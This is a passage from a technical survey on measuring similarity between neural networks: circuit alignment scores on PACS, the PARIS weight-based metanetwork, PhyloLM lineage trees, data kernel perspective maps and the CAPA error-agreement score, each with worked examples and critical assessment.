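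Whether activations are good enough in practice has to be tested. In *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that learned to recognize balanced brackets from examples that fitted more than one rule. Observing the attention patterns was enough to predict how the models would behave on unfamiliar inputs. Attention patterns are not the same as CKA, but the result shows that one can sometimes predict behaviour on new data without intervening in the network.

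### Forty-eight models on PACS

The main benchmark, PACS, has photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes. Banerjee and colleagues trained 48 models, covering every combination of four architectures, four training objectives and three regularization settings. The objectives were:

- **ERM**, ordinary training to reduce the average error.
- **IRM**, which looks for features that one final classifier can use equally well in every domain.
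- **CORAL**, which makes the features' covariances similar across domains.
- **DANN**, which trains the features so that a second network can't tell which domain an image came from.

Each model was trained on three domains and tested on the fourth. The table shows the rank correlation between each predictor and the accuracy on the unseen domain. It includes two larger benchmarks, Office-Home (65 classes in four domains) and DomainNet (345 classes in six). SVCCA is a form of canonical correlation that first discards the directions in which activations vary least.

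| Predictor | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS, treelet kernel | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| CAS, optimal transport | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| CAS, random walks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy on new images from the training domains | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| SVCCA | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| RSA | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The optimal transport kernel matches the nodes of two circuits so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The random walk kernel may have come last because its settings multiply the weight of longer walks by 0.0001. If this factor applies at every step, as is usual, the kernel compares little more than single edges. Banerjee and colleagues used the treelet kernel for their main results because it separated same-class from different-class circuits most clearly.

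The correlation was also high among models with the same objective (0.89 to 0.96) and among models with the same architecture (0.91 to 0.95), so it doesn't come only from differences between the four objectives.

Extraction noise doesn't explain the results either. Circuits extracted from different samples of the same PACS domain had an average dissimilarity of 0.096, compared with 0.501 for circuits from different domains. Several circuit comparisons in the previous section lacked this check.

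The score also responds to gradual changes. Banerjee and colleagues used an image generator to turn paintings into photographs step by step without changing their content. The alignment between the original and altered images fell steadily for all four architectures and all three kernels.

### How far to trust the 0.88

The comparison with CKA is hard to interpret. CKA requires the same inputs on both sides, but PACS contains different images in each domain, and Banerjee and colleagues don't explain how they paired a photograph with a sketch. They also describe the baselines in two incompatible ways, once as comparing final-layer features and once as comparing numerical summaries of the circuit graphs. The low figures for CKA, SVCCA and RSA may therefore reflect how the methods were applied.

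Accuracy on the training domains is a more useful baseline, and the score beats it by 0.15 on PACS. But the strength of this baseline depends heavily on which models are tested. *Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also predicts accuracy from circuits, using unlabelled images from the new domain. Its supplement reports results for vision transformers trained on one PACS domain and tested on another. Across the 12 pairs of domains, accuracy on the training domain had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the new one, and the best of three circuit measures averaged 0.90. Those models ranged from untrained starting weights to strong pretrained ones, which makes them easier to rank. A correlation of 0.88 is therefore not impressive on its own, and the advantage over simpler predictors might shrink in another set of models.

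The 48 models are also unusual in that those trained with ERM had the lowest accuracy on new domains and those trained with IRM the highest. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) found almost no difference between methods when they tuned each with equal care. On PACS, ERM reached 85.7%, CORAL 86.0%, DANN 84.6% and IRM 84.4%. Banerjee and colleagues trained adapters on frozen networks, which may explain the contrast, but it is still unclear how well the score would rank carefully tuned models.

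It is also unclear where the accuracies come from. According to the main text, they were measured on the held-out domain, but a footnote attributes them to the code repository of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. In one table, accuracy changes with the threshold for drawing edges, even though that threshold doesn't affect the trained network. Perhaps those figures are the accuracy of the circuit alone.

The correlation may be a little too high because the number of units, adapter size and edge threshold used to extract circuits were the ones that gave the highest correlation with accuracy on the unseen domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn against using test data to choose settings. The effect is probably modest, since the correlation on PACS stayed between 0.71 and 0.88 under every setting in the table, always above that for CKA. The significance tests add little evidence because they used only ten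 random permutations, too few to give a p-value below about 0.09.

### The assumption that links the score to accuracy

Banerjee and colleagues call the score "provably consistent", but the proof concerns only how reliably a few domains estimate a network's average score over all domains. Suppose two networks' average scores differ by $m$, and the difference varies between domains with standard deviation $\sigma$. If one draws $M$ domains at random, the probability of ranking the two networks in the wrong order is at most

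$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M\,m^2}.$$

With three domains and both $m$ and $\sigma$ equal to 0.1, this limit is 0.33. If $m$ is 0.05, the limit is 1.33, which is uninformative. PACS leaves only three domains for training, and they are not a random sample of all possible kinds of image.

To predict accuracy from the score, Banerjee and colleagues assume that whenever one network is more accurate than another across domains, it also has a higher average score. They don't prove this, but they check it on their 48 models, where a correlation of 0.88 means that it holds for most pairs but not all. They acknowledge the exceptions and say that most involve networks with similar accuracy.

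Their theoretical argument covers only networks with perfect accuracy in every domain. For such a network, they argue, circuits for the same class must be more alike than circuits for different classes. The argument assumes that every class has some images that could belong to either domain, but they measured almost no overlap between photographs and sketches. Even if the argument holds, it guarantees only a positive score. A perfect network could have a similarity of 0.3 between same-class circuits and 0.2 between different-class circuits, for a score of 0.1, while a less accurate network scored 0.6.

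*Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization* draws a more direct theoretical link between accuracy and a different score, which measures how consistently a transformer's internal representations respond when one component of the input changes. The paper uses this score to prove a limit on how much accuracy the model can lose on new combinations of familiar components. The score correlated at 0.94 with accuracy on such combinations in two language benchmarks, but the test covered only four architectures.

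## Predicting internal similarity from the weights alone

Most of the scores so far require running both networks on the same inputs. Those that use only the weights either discard too much information, like persistence diagrams, or cover few architectures, like tensor similarity. In *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026) trained a neural network to do the comparison instead. Their method, PARIS, takes the weights of two trained networks and predicts how similar their layers' activations would be, without running either one.

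### Graph metanetworks

A metanetwork is a neural network that takes another network's weights as input. A graph metanetwork turns those weights into a weight graph and processes it with a graph neural network. People have used metanetworks for tasks such as detecting backdoors and predicting a classifier's accuracy without testing it.

The usual design computes something for every unit and every weight, so large networks need a lot of computation. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) reports that nearly all earlier methods stopped at networks with tens of thousands of parameters. One exception handled a language model with about 111 million parameters, but only by sampling 5% of the edges, and it took over ten seconds per prediction. Their method merges all the nodes of a layer, attention head or block into one after the first few steps, which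 let them process vision transformers with up to 86 million parameters.

*Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) points out that a small change to the input network's weights can substantially alter a metanetwork's output while barely changing the function that network computes.

### The graph upstream of a layer

Lin and colleagues use the word "site" for any place where one can record activations. In their experiments, the sites are the outputs of the blocks in a ResNet or vision transformer. For each site, PARIS builds a graph of everything that affects the site's activations, including the weights, biases and normalization statistics of all earlier layers. Later layers can't affect the site, so the graph omits them. In the toy network from the first section, the graph for the hidden layer contains the incoming weights 2 and −1 but not the outgoing weights 1 and 3. Graphs of whole networks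 gave worse predictions, especially when there were few networks to learn from.

Swapping two hidden units in a weight graph only renames nodes, because each unit keeps its edges. The metanetwork doesn't use the names, so its prediction doesn't change.

Attention heads need a further step, because renaming nodes can't account for the freedom in their query and key matrices. PARIS therefore multiplies the matrices together before drawing the graph:

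$$C^{QK}=W_QW_K^\top,\qquad C^{VO}=W_VW_O.$$

The product $W_QW_K^\top$ determines where the head attends, and $W_VW_O$ determines what it writes to the residual stream. Replacing $W_Q$ with $W_QA$ and $W_K$ with $W_KA^{-\top}$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves the first product unchanged, because $W_QAA^{-1}W_K^\top = W_QW_K^\top$. Similarly, if the weights were single numbers, a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 would give the same product as 4 and 1.5. The graph has a node for the head, and the entries of the two products become the weights of the edges attached to that node.

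### From graphs to a predicted score

The metanetwork then uses message passing to summarize the graph:

1. Every node starts with a list of 128 numbers computed from its type and other attributes.
2. Every edge sends a message. The message is the sending node's list after a learned linear map, multiplied entry by entry by numbers computed from the edge's weight.
3. Every node adds up its incoming messages, also takes their average, and combines both with its own list to get a new list.
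4. After six rounds of steps 2 and 3, the metanetwork averages the lists over the nodes at the site and, separately, over the whole graph.

Messages also travel backwards along each edge. All nodes and edges share the same learned functions within a round, so one metanetwork can process networks of different widths and depths.

PARIS has two versions. PARIS-Ind converts the two averages into an embedding $z$, a list of 128 numbers that describes the site. For sites $u$ and $v$, the predicted dissimilarity is

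$$\hat y=1-\exp\big(-\varepsilon\,\lVert M(z_u-z_v)\rVert\big),$$

where each target score has its own learned matrix $M$ and number $\varepsilon$. One can compute each embedding once and reuse it in every comparison. PARIS-Joint instead processes the two graphs together. After message passing, cross-attention lets information about each network's operations and heads influence how the metanetwork describes the other's. This is more flexible, but most of the work has to be repeated for every pair.

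### The networks and the target scores

Lin and colleagues trained 2,000 ResNets with 20 to 56 layers and 1,350 vision transformers with two to six blocks, on CIFAR-10 or its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. This took about 658 GPU hours. Half of the networks served for training the metanetworks, a quarter for choosing settings and a quarter for testing. To get the correct answers, the researchers ran the networks on 1,000 images and measured five kinds of dissimilarity between sites:

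- linear CKA, converted to a distance by $\sqrt{1-\mathrm{CKA}}$;
- 1 minus a version of CKA in which the similarity of two inputs falls off with their distance;
- GULP, which measures how differently linear predictors behave when fitted to the two representations;
- 1 minus the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap;
- readout disagreement, the share of held-out images on which linear classifiers trained on the two representations choose different classes.

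The training penalizes inaccurate predicted values and pairs ranked in the wrong order. Using both penalties worked better than using either alone.

### How accurate the predictions are

The main test used pairs of sites from different test networks and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual dissimilarity. The eight baselines included simple facts about the architecture, such as depth and parameter count, summary statistics of the weights, and other metanetworks. Among the methods that encode each site separately, PARIS-Ind performed best in three of the four combinations of architecture and dataset, with large leads on vision transformers. PARIS-Joint performed better than PARIS-Ind.

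A smaller experiment with 50 ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 shows how much the correlation depends on the target. The baseline is the cosine similarity between the networks' convolutional filters.

| Target | Filter similarity | PARIS-Ind | PARIS-Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| CKA with distance fall-off | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| GULP | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
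| Readout disagreement | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

Comparing filters position by position was bound to do badly because renumbering the channels changes the result. When the researchers trained 60 ResNets under a constraint that makes their filters directly comparable, filter similarity reached correlations of 0.74 to 0.95, and PARIS's were at most 0.07 higher.

Tensor similarity can handle three-layer linear networks exactly. On 300 of these networks, its correlation with linear CKA was 0.94, compared with 0.95 for PARIS-Ind and 0.97 for PARIS-Joint. PARIS had a clearer lead on the other four targets, but tensor similarity wasn't designed to predict them. A learned predictor is therefore most useful for networks that have no suitable formula.

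A predictor could do fairly well from the depth of each site alone, because early layers tend to resemble other early layers. Lin and colleagues tested predictors that used only depth or other basic facts about the architecture, and these did much worse than PARIS. PARIS still did better when every comparison was between sites at the same relative depth. A harder test would compare only sites at the same position in networks with the same architecture, trained from different seeds, so that only the weights could explain why some pairs are more alike than others.

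### Finding similar layers

In the retrieval test, PARIS received one site as a query and ranked sites from many other test networks by predicted dissimilarity. Regret is the difference in true dissimilarity to the query between the closest of the five highest-ranked sites and the closest site in the whole collection. If these dissimilarities are 0.13 and 0.10, the regret is 0.03. PARIS-Ind had the lowest regret among methods that encode sites separately, and PARIS-Joint had even lower regret.

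Lin and colleagues also proved that picking only the top-ranked site gives an expected regret of at most $\sqrt{2Kr}$, where $K$ is the number of candidates and $r$ is the mean squared error of the predictions. This guarantee is weak, since with 200 candidates and a typical error of 0.05 ($r = 0.0025$), the limit is 1, the largest regret possible. The support for using PARIS to find layers therefore comes from the experiments.

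### Stitching as a test

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. One takes the first $i$ layers of a network $f$ and the layers after layer $j$ of a network $g$, and joins them with a small trainable map $T$:

$$h(x)=g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big).$$

Both networks stay frozen, and $T$ is usually a linear map plus a constant. If the combined network is about as accurate as $g$, the two layers count as compatible. Almudévar and Ortega call two representations functionally similar for a task only if good stitches exist in both directions. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) explains that the result depends partly on how one trains $T$. Training it to produce the correct labels, or to reproduce $g$'s outputs, can be too lenient, while training it to reproduce $g$'s activations at the join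 can be too strict, because it penalizes differences that would not change $g$'s output.

In an experiment by Smith and colleagues (2025), networks trained to rely on different visual cues could still be stitched together. Suppose $f$ recognizes cows by the grass around them and $g$ recognizes them by their shape. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the stitching map $T$ can learn to translate "grass" into "cow shape". The stitched network is then accurate, although $f$ and $g$ would disagree about a cow on a beach.

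Athanasiadis and colleagues propose training $T$ on artificial images, each made by adjusting random noise until $f$ represents the result almost exactly as it represents a real photograph. In the cow example, such an image might be green without showing a cow. Since $g$ wouldn't respond to it as a cow, a $T$ trained to match $g$'s responses can't learn the false translation. They then test the stitched network on ordinary photographs. With this change, two networks came out as much less similar if they relied on different cues, or if only one had learned to resist adversarial images.

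Lin and colleagues used stitching for a more practical purpose, to find connections that preserve accuracy. In each test they fixed the later network and offered 20 possible connections to the early layers of other networks. PARIS chose five, and the researchers trained a map for each and kept the best. Its choices lost less accuracy than those of any other selection method and came close to the result of trying all 20. PARIS-Ind did best on CIFAR-10 and PARIS-Joint on CIFAR-100, although neither was trained on stitching results. Five random choices out of 20 would include the best connection a quarter of the time, but PARIS also worked with pools of up to 200. This is good evidence that the predictions help people reuse parts of networks. Because the tests used ordinary stitching, they don't show that the joined networks rely on the same cues.

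### Unfamiliar architectures and cost

When Lin and colleagues trained PARIS on narrower networks and tested it on wider ones, both versions beat the other metanetworks. A single metanetwork trained on ResNets and vision transformers together also worked on both, with some loss of accuracy. But Lin and colleagues didn't test PARIS on a family of architectures it hadn't been trained on.

The closest they came was an experiment with 72 versions of the image encoder from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The predictions were informative there, but only after the researchers had adapted PARIS on 48 of the 72. All 72 also came from the same pretrained model, so they were probably more alike than independently trained networks. Using PARIS on a new kind of network will therefore probably require a sizeable collection of such networks with measured similarities.

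Whether this saves time depends on the number of comparisons. Lin and colleagues timed each method on 200 sites, each from a different network.

| Method | Preparation | Time per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring activations | About 74 seconds | 40.5 ms |
| PARIS-Ind | About 177 seconds | 1.1 ms |
| PARIS-Joint | About 183 seconds | 265 ms |

At these speeds, PARIS-Ind becomes faster than direct measurement after about 2,600 pairs. It would compare all 19,900 pairs in a little over three minutes, against about 15 minutes for direct measurement. PARIS-Joint would need about an hour and a half, so the more accurate version makes sense only when one can't run the networks or has no suitable images. These figures exclude the time needed to train PARIS and the networks it learned from.

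### What the predictions leave out

PARIS is trained to reproduce its target scores, so even a perfect version would miss anything those scores don't capture. The scores come from one set of ordinary test images, which may not reveal a backdoor, and using different images would require retraining PARIS. Because the graph includes only what is upstream of a hidden layer, PARIS-Ind must give that layer a dissimilarity of zero when two networks have identical weights up to it, even if their weights after it are opposite, as in an earlier example. PARIS also scores pairs of sites, and Lin and colleagues leave open how to combine those scores into one figure for two whole networks.

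Rescaling a hidden unit can change the true score at that unit's own layer, but not at later sites. It also changes the graph's edge weights, so PARIS isn't guaranteed to make the same prediction for those later sites. When Lin and colleagues rescaled units in ResNets, the correlations between predicted and true scores stayed fairly stable. PARIS also isn't guaranteed to make the same prediction after the residual stream is rotated, although rotation doesn't change CKA.

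### Learning which connections matter in simulated circuits

In *Learning the Architectural Features That Predict Functional Similarity of Neural Networks*, Haber and Schneidman (2022) had already learned a similarity score from the wiring of simulated brain circuits. The simulated neurons fire brief pulses, called spikes, when their input is strong enough, and each connection either excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. The circuits included all 4,096 possible wirings of four excitatory neurons and 10,000 random circuits of 15 neurons.

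Every circuit received the same input spikes for 30 seconds. The researchers recorded which neurons fired in each 20-millisecond interval, then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how often each firing pattern occurred in two circuits. They call this functional similarity, but it is closer to what we call representational similarity, because it covers the activity of every neuron.

Standard graph distances predicted internal similarity poorly. The distances tested were based on the number of connections that differ, the differences in connection strength, or the eigenvalues of matrices derived from the graphs. Circuits with very similar wiring behaved similarly, but for less similar circuits, the distance in wiring was almost no help in predicting behaviour. Some four-neuron circuits with hardly any connections in common responded in nearly the same way.

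Haber and Schneidman therefore learned a distance from data. They listed the differences between two circuits' connection strengths as a vector $\Delta g$ and fitted a matrix $M$ so that $\Delta g^\top M\,\Delta g$ matched the measured dissimilarity. On circuits held out from the fitting, it was far more accurate than any of the standard distances. Looking inside $M$, they found that it relied mostly on the total input and total output of each neuron. If $\Delta G_{kl}$ is the difference in the connection from neuron $k$ to neuron $l$, a simpler formula did nearly as well:

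$$D\approx\sum_l\alpha_l\Big(\sum_k\Delta G_{kl}\Big)^2+\sum_k\beta_k\Big(\sum_l\Delta G_{kl}\Big)^2.$$

Suppose A excites C and B excites D in one circuit, while A excites D and B excites C in another, and all the connections have the same strength. The circuits differ in four connections, but every neuron has the same total input and output in both, so the formula gives 0. The standard distances did not capture this kind of cancellation. When the input came from spikes recorded in a mouse's visual cortex during a film, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured dissimilarity. The formula also worked for circuits of up to 1,000 neurons. In circuits of 50 and 100 neurons, shuffling the connections changed the activity least when it preserved each neuron's total input, more when it preserved total output, and most when the shuffle was complete.

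These circuits were random, and most of the experiments gave all the neurons similar input, so it probably mattered little whether C received input from A or B. In a trained classifier, A might respond to ears and B to wheels, and exchanging their connections could ruin the network while leaving the totals unchanged. The formula also requires circuits of the same size and a known partner for every neuron. PARIS requires neither, which makes it much better suited to networks trained from different seeds.

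## Family trees and maps of models built from their outputs

Many companies let outsiders see only a language model's answers, which rules out methods that need weights or activations. Outsiders can still draw a graph in which each node is a whole model and the edges depend on how similarly the models respond to the same prompts. In *PhyloLM*, Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024) drew such a graph as a family tree, with a method geneticists use to work out how populations are related.

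### Prompts as genes

A gene can come in several variants, called alleles, and geneticists compare two populations by how common each allele is in each. In PhyloLM, a model plays the part of a population, a prompt plays the part of a gene, and the possible next tokens are the alleles. Yax and colleagues took lines from collections of mathematical text and programming problems, cut each one off after 20 to 100 characters, and had every model continue each fragment many times. If $P_1(a\mid g)$ is the share of model 1's continuations of prompt $g$ that begin with $a$, the similarity of two models is

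$$S=\frac{\sum_g\sum_a P_1(a\mid g)\,P_2(a\mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_g\sum_a P_1(a\mid g)^2\;\sum_g\sum_a P_2(a\mid g)^2}},$$

and their distance is $D=-\log S$.

Suppose the only prompt is "She opened the". Model 1 continues with "door" 60% of the time and "box" 40%, while model 2 continues with "door" 60% and "letter" 40%. The numerator is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and each sum under the root is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The similarity is 0.36/0.52, or 0.69, and the distance is 0.37. If we add the prompt "May the force be with", which both models always complete with "you", the similarity rises to 1.36/1.52, or 0.89. Prompts with one obvious continuation therefore make models look more alike, and Yax and colleagues looked for prompts that leave some room for variation.

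Models also divide text into tokens differently. "Biden" may be a single token in one model and two tokens, "Bi" and "den", in another, so the method compares the first four characters of each continuation instead of the first token.

Yax and colleagues chose 128 prompts with 32 samples each, or 4,096 short queries per model. This takes about a tenth of the text needed for MMLU, a common multiple-choice benchmark. More prompts made the similarities vary less between sets of prompts. Too few samples made all models look different, because two models rarely produce the same word when each is sampled once. Even 32 samples leave some of this bias. If a model's squared probabilities add up to 0.3 on a typical prompt, two independent sets of 32 samples from that model have an expected similarity of about 0.93, not 1.

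### From distances to a tree

PhyloLM builds its tree by neighbour joining, which does more than pair up the closest models. Take four models with these distances:

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| B | | 6 | 9 |
| C | | | 5 |

A and C are the closest pair, but they may be close only because neither has changed much, while B and D have moved far from everything. Neighbour joining corrects for this by choosing the pair with the smallest value of

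$$(n-2)\,d(i,j)-\sum_k d(i,k)-\sum_k d(j,k),$$

where $n$ is the number of models. For A and C the value is 6 − 14 − 14 = −22, and for A and B it is 10 − 14 − 20 = −24. The method therefore joins A to B at a new node, works out the distance from that node to the remaining models, and repeats. The finished tree has A and B on one side and C and D on the other. A and C have branches of length 1, B and D have branches of length 4, and a link of length 1 connects the two sides. The path lengths reproduce all six distances exactly.

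The method produces a tree from any table of distances, whether or not the models descend from one another. The tree has no starting point unless one adds it afterwards, and it puts every model at the tip of a branch. Putting everything at the tips suits biology, where common ancestors are usually extinct. But Mistral 7B is still available, and the tree puts it at a tip just like the models that others made from it.

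### How well the trees recover known ancestry

Yax and colleagues first tested five descendants of Mistral 7B that had no documented descendants, so that no model in the test would be an ancestor of another. The tree from the mathematical prompts matched the documented history. The tree from the programming prompts had the right branching but the wrong starting point. The test was small, since five models can form only 15 trees if the starting point is ignored.

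They then placed 111 open models and 45 closed ones. The Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom families formed clear clusters, and the Llama models also separated by version and size. OPT, Pythia and some Falcon models were mixed together, although they come from different organizations. Yax and colleagues point out that models in this group were trained on versions of the same collection of web pages. They drew a separate tree for chat models, because a chat interface adds hidden text to the prompt, so the models no longer continue the same fragment. They could place only 14 of the 45 closed models in the main tree with the open ones.

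The later *One Token Is Enough* (2026) builds a tree by comparing the probabilities of models' single-token answers. For 163 models with at least one relative in the collection, the most similar model belonged to the same documented family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. Cutting the tree into 19 groups barely recovered the families, scoring 0.023 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because one "family" was a mixture of unrelated models. Still, a model's nearest neighbours appear to be better evidence of ancestry than the tree's large branches.

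Branch lengths are also hard to interpret. *LLM DNA* (2025) built a neighbour-joining tree that roughly followed the order in which models appeared, and inferred from the branch lengths that Qwen and Gemma evolve faster than Llama. But it placed the start of the tree halfway between the most distant models, which makes sense only if all lineages change at about the same speed.

### Telling parent from child

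Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two models came from the other. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) infer the direction from the probability each model gives to particular texts. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower dataset, raises the probability a model gives to that dataset, and later descendants tend to keep the increase. Suppose someone fine-tunes a base model on recipes to make A, then fine-tunes A on legal questions to make B. B gives a higher probability than A only to the legal questions, but a higher probability than the base model to both datasets, so A is the better candidate for B's parent.

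The method gives every ordered pair of models a weight on this basis and finds the tree with the highest total. Across 25 small trees, it identified the right parent 74% of the time when given the original fine-tuning examples. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time in a seven-model tree. But the user must know all the fine-tuning tasks and know or estimate which model is the base. No model in the tree can be missing, and the provider has to reveal probabilities as well as answers.

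Outputs can reveal that one model was built from another even when the two do different tasks. *ModelDiff* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), an early method for image models, pairs ordinary images with adversarial versions and measures the distance between a model's two outputs for each pair. It then compares the models' lists of distances by cosine similarity. Suppose three image pairs give distances of (0.9, 0.9, 0.1) in one model, (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) in a second and (0.1, 0.9, 0.8) in a third. The first and second lists have a similarity of 0.998, and the first and third have 0.64. The models do not need the same output classes, because ModelDiff compares each output only with another from the same model. It uses adversarial images because unrelated models react alike to ordinary ones. On 144 pairs in which one model came from the other by fine-tuning, compression or imitation, ModelDiff gave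 the right result 91.7% of the time.

### Predicting benchmark scores

Yax and colleagues also predicted models' scores on six benchmarks from their PhyloLM similarities to other models. They fitted the predictor on all families but one, then tested it on the family left out. The predicted and true scores had an average correlation of 0.68, and the similarities explained about 48% of the variance. The average correlation within single families was 0.64, so differences between families don't fully explain the result. Model size may explain some of it, since larger models generally score higher and the tree partly separates models by size.

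### The data kernel perspective space

The data kernel described earlier compares models' internal representations. A successor, the data kernel perspective space, needs only their answers and produces a map instead of a tree. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, construct it as follows:

1. Ask $n$ models the same $m$ questions, $r$ times each.
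2. Pass every answer through one embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists.
3. For each model and question, average the $r$ lists. Model $i$ now has a table $\bar X_i$ with one row per question.
4. Measure the distance between every two models as $D_{ij}=\frac1m\lVert \bar X_i-\bar X_j\rVert_F$.
5. Turn these distances into a map by multidimensional scaling.

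For example, suppose two models' average answers to one question are at (0, 0) and (0.3, 0.4), and their average answers to another question are the same. The tables differ by 0.5 in total, so the distance is 0.25.

Averaging a model's answers discards their variety, so a model that always gives a neutral answer can end up at the same point as one that praises half the time and condemns half the time. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that capturing some properties of models requires a distance that compares whole distributions of answers.

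### How many questions and repeats the map needs

*Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* proves that the estimated map approaches the true map, which is based on each model's exact average answers, as each question is repeated more times. The number of questions can grow at any rate as long as the variance of the answers stays bounded, because averaging $r$ answers divides their variance by $r$ regardless of the number of questions. Helm and colleagues proved that predictions based on the estimated map then approach those based on the true map.

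The distance formula in these two papers divides the norm of the difference between two tables by the number of questions, $m$. If the embeddings are bounded, that norm grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt m$, so every distance shrinks towards zero as $m$ grows, and in the limit all the models land on the same point. With a fixed set of questions, dividing by $m$ only changes the scale of the map. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by dividing by $\sqrt m$ instead.

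Acharyya and colleagues also bound the error for a finite number of answers. Under further assumptions, the error vanishes if the number of models grows more slowly than $\sqrt{mr}$, so twice as many models require at least four times as many answers from each. The theorem contains an unspecified constant, so it can't be used to calculate how many answers are enough for a given accuracy. In a simulation with 25 models, the average error was 0.149 and the bound was 0.376, but they had set the constant to 0.0005 themselves, so the simulation can't confirm the size of the bound.

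*Consistent estimation* reports that, in experiments, asking more questions worked better than repeating the same ones, both for 10 versions of a Llama model and for 20 versions of an image generator that were each told to imitate a different artist. Helm and colleagues collected only one answer per question, although their theorems require the number of repeats to grow. The noise in single answers adds to every squared distance, and asking more questions doesn't remove it. But if all the models' answers vary about equally, every squared distance increases by about the same amount, and the closest models remain the closest.

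The choice of questions matters too. Helm and colleagues fine-tuned 50 copies of a Llama model. For half of them, the training data included questions about politics, which stood in for sensitive information. A classifier then used the map to predict which copies had seen the political data. Maps built with ten political questions worked about as well for this as maps built with 50 questions on unrelated topics.

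### What a position on the map predicts

In another experiment, Helm and colleagues made 550 "models" from one Llama model, each with a different sentence placed before every question. Half of the sentences were about the statistician R. A. Fisher's scientific work and half about his support for eugenics. The map separated the two groups, and a model's nearest neighbour helped predict how often that model would answer yes to "Was RA Fisher great?". All 550 have the same weights, so the map describes how a model behaves with a particular prompt, and points far apart on it can be the same network.

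Helm and colleagues also compared the map with known ancestry, using 58 models linked by fine-tuning or by merging weights. They predicted how toxic a model's language was, either from its nearest neighbour on the map or from its documented relatives. The map gave better predictions when it was built from enough questions, though it had an advantage because those questions came from the same collection of prompts that they used to measure toxicity. Even so, the result shows that a model's relatives can be poor predictors of its behaviour.

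Other versions of the map have looser requirements. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) compares models that answered different questions by giving more weight to pairs of similar questions. *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-agent Systems* (2025) follows models over time. Points can also represent human work. In *Data Kernel Perspective Space Performance Guarantees for Synthetic Data from Transformer Models* (2026), Browder, Duh and colleagues placed human Zulu translations of 1,000 English sentences on the same map as a translation program's output. In the map of ten repeated runs, the main axis separated the human from the program, and the next two axes showed variation between the runs.

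### Why raw agreement misleads

On tests with right answers, high agreement between two accurate models is weak evidence that they work alike. If each model is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will still both be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a score called CAPA. For multiple-choice questions, the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. The agreement expected by chance is

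$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\overline{\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\right)},$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, $k$ is the number of options, and the last bar is an average over questions. The score is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Suppose two models always answer with full confidence and agree on 88% of four-option questions. If both are 90% accurate, chance agreement is 0.813 and the score is 0.36. If both are 60% accurate, chance agreement is 0.413 and the score is 0.80. An older measure, error consistency, is based only on whether each answer is right or wrong, so it counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

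CAPA doesn't test whether two models compute the same function. If two identical models give the right answer a probability of 0.6 on every two-option question, their observed agreement is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The agreement expected by chance is also 0.52, so their score is 0. The score rises above 0 only when the models do worse on the same questions or favour the same wrong options.

### How often models make the same mistakes

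Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Growing confidence could explain some of this trend, since it raises CAPA, but other measures showed consistent trends. Similarity also affects how models grade other models. Across nine such judges, a model's grade had an average correlation of 0.84 with its similarity to the judge, and a weaker link remained after controlling for the graded model's accuracy.

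*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure: how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The last column assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because one option was attractive. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%. Answering habits can also look like shared errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that, apart from overall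 skill, the strongest pattern across 24 models' errors was a preference for certain answer letters, and that it depended on one small Llama model.

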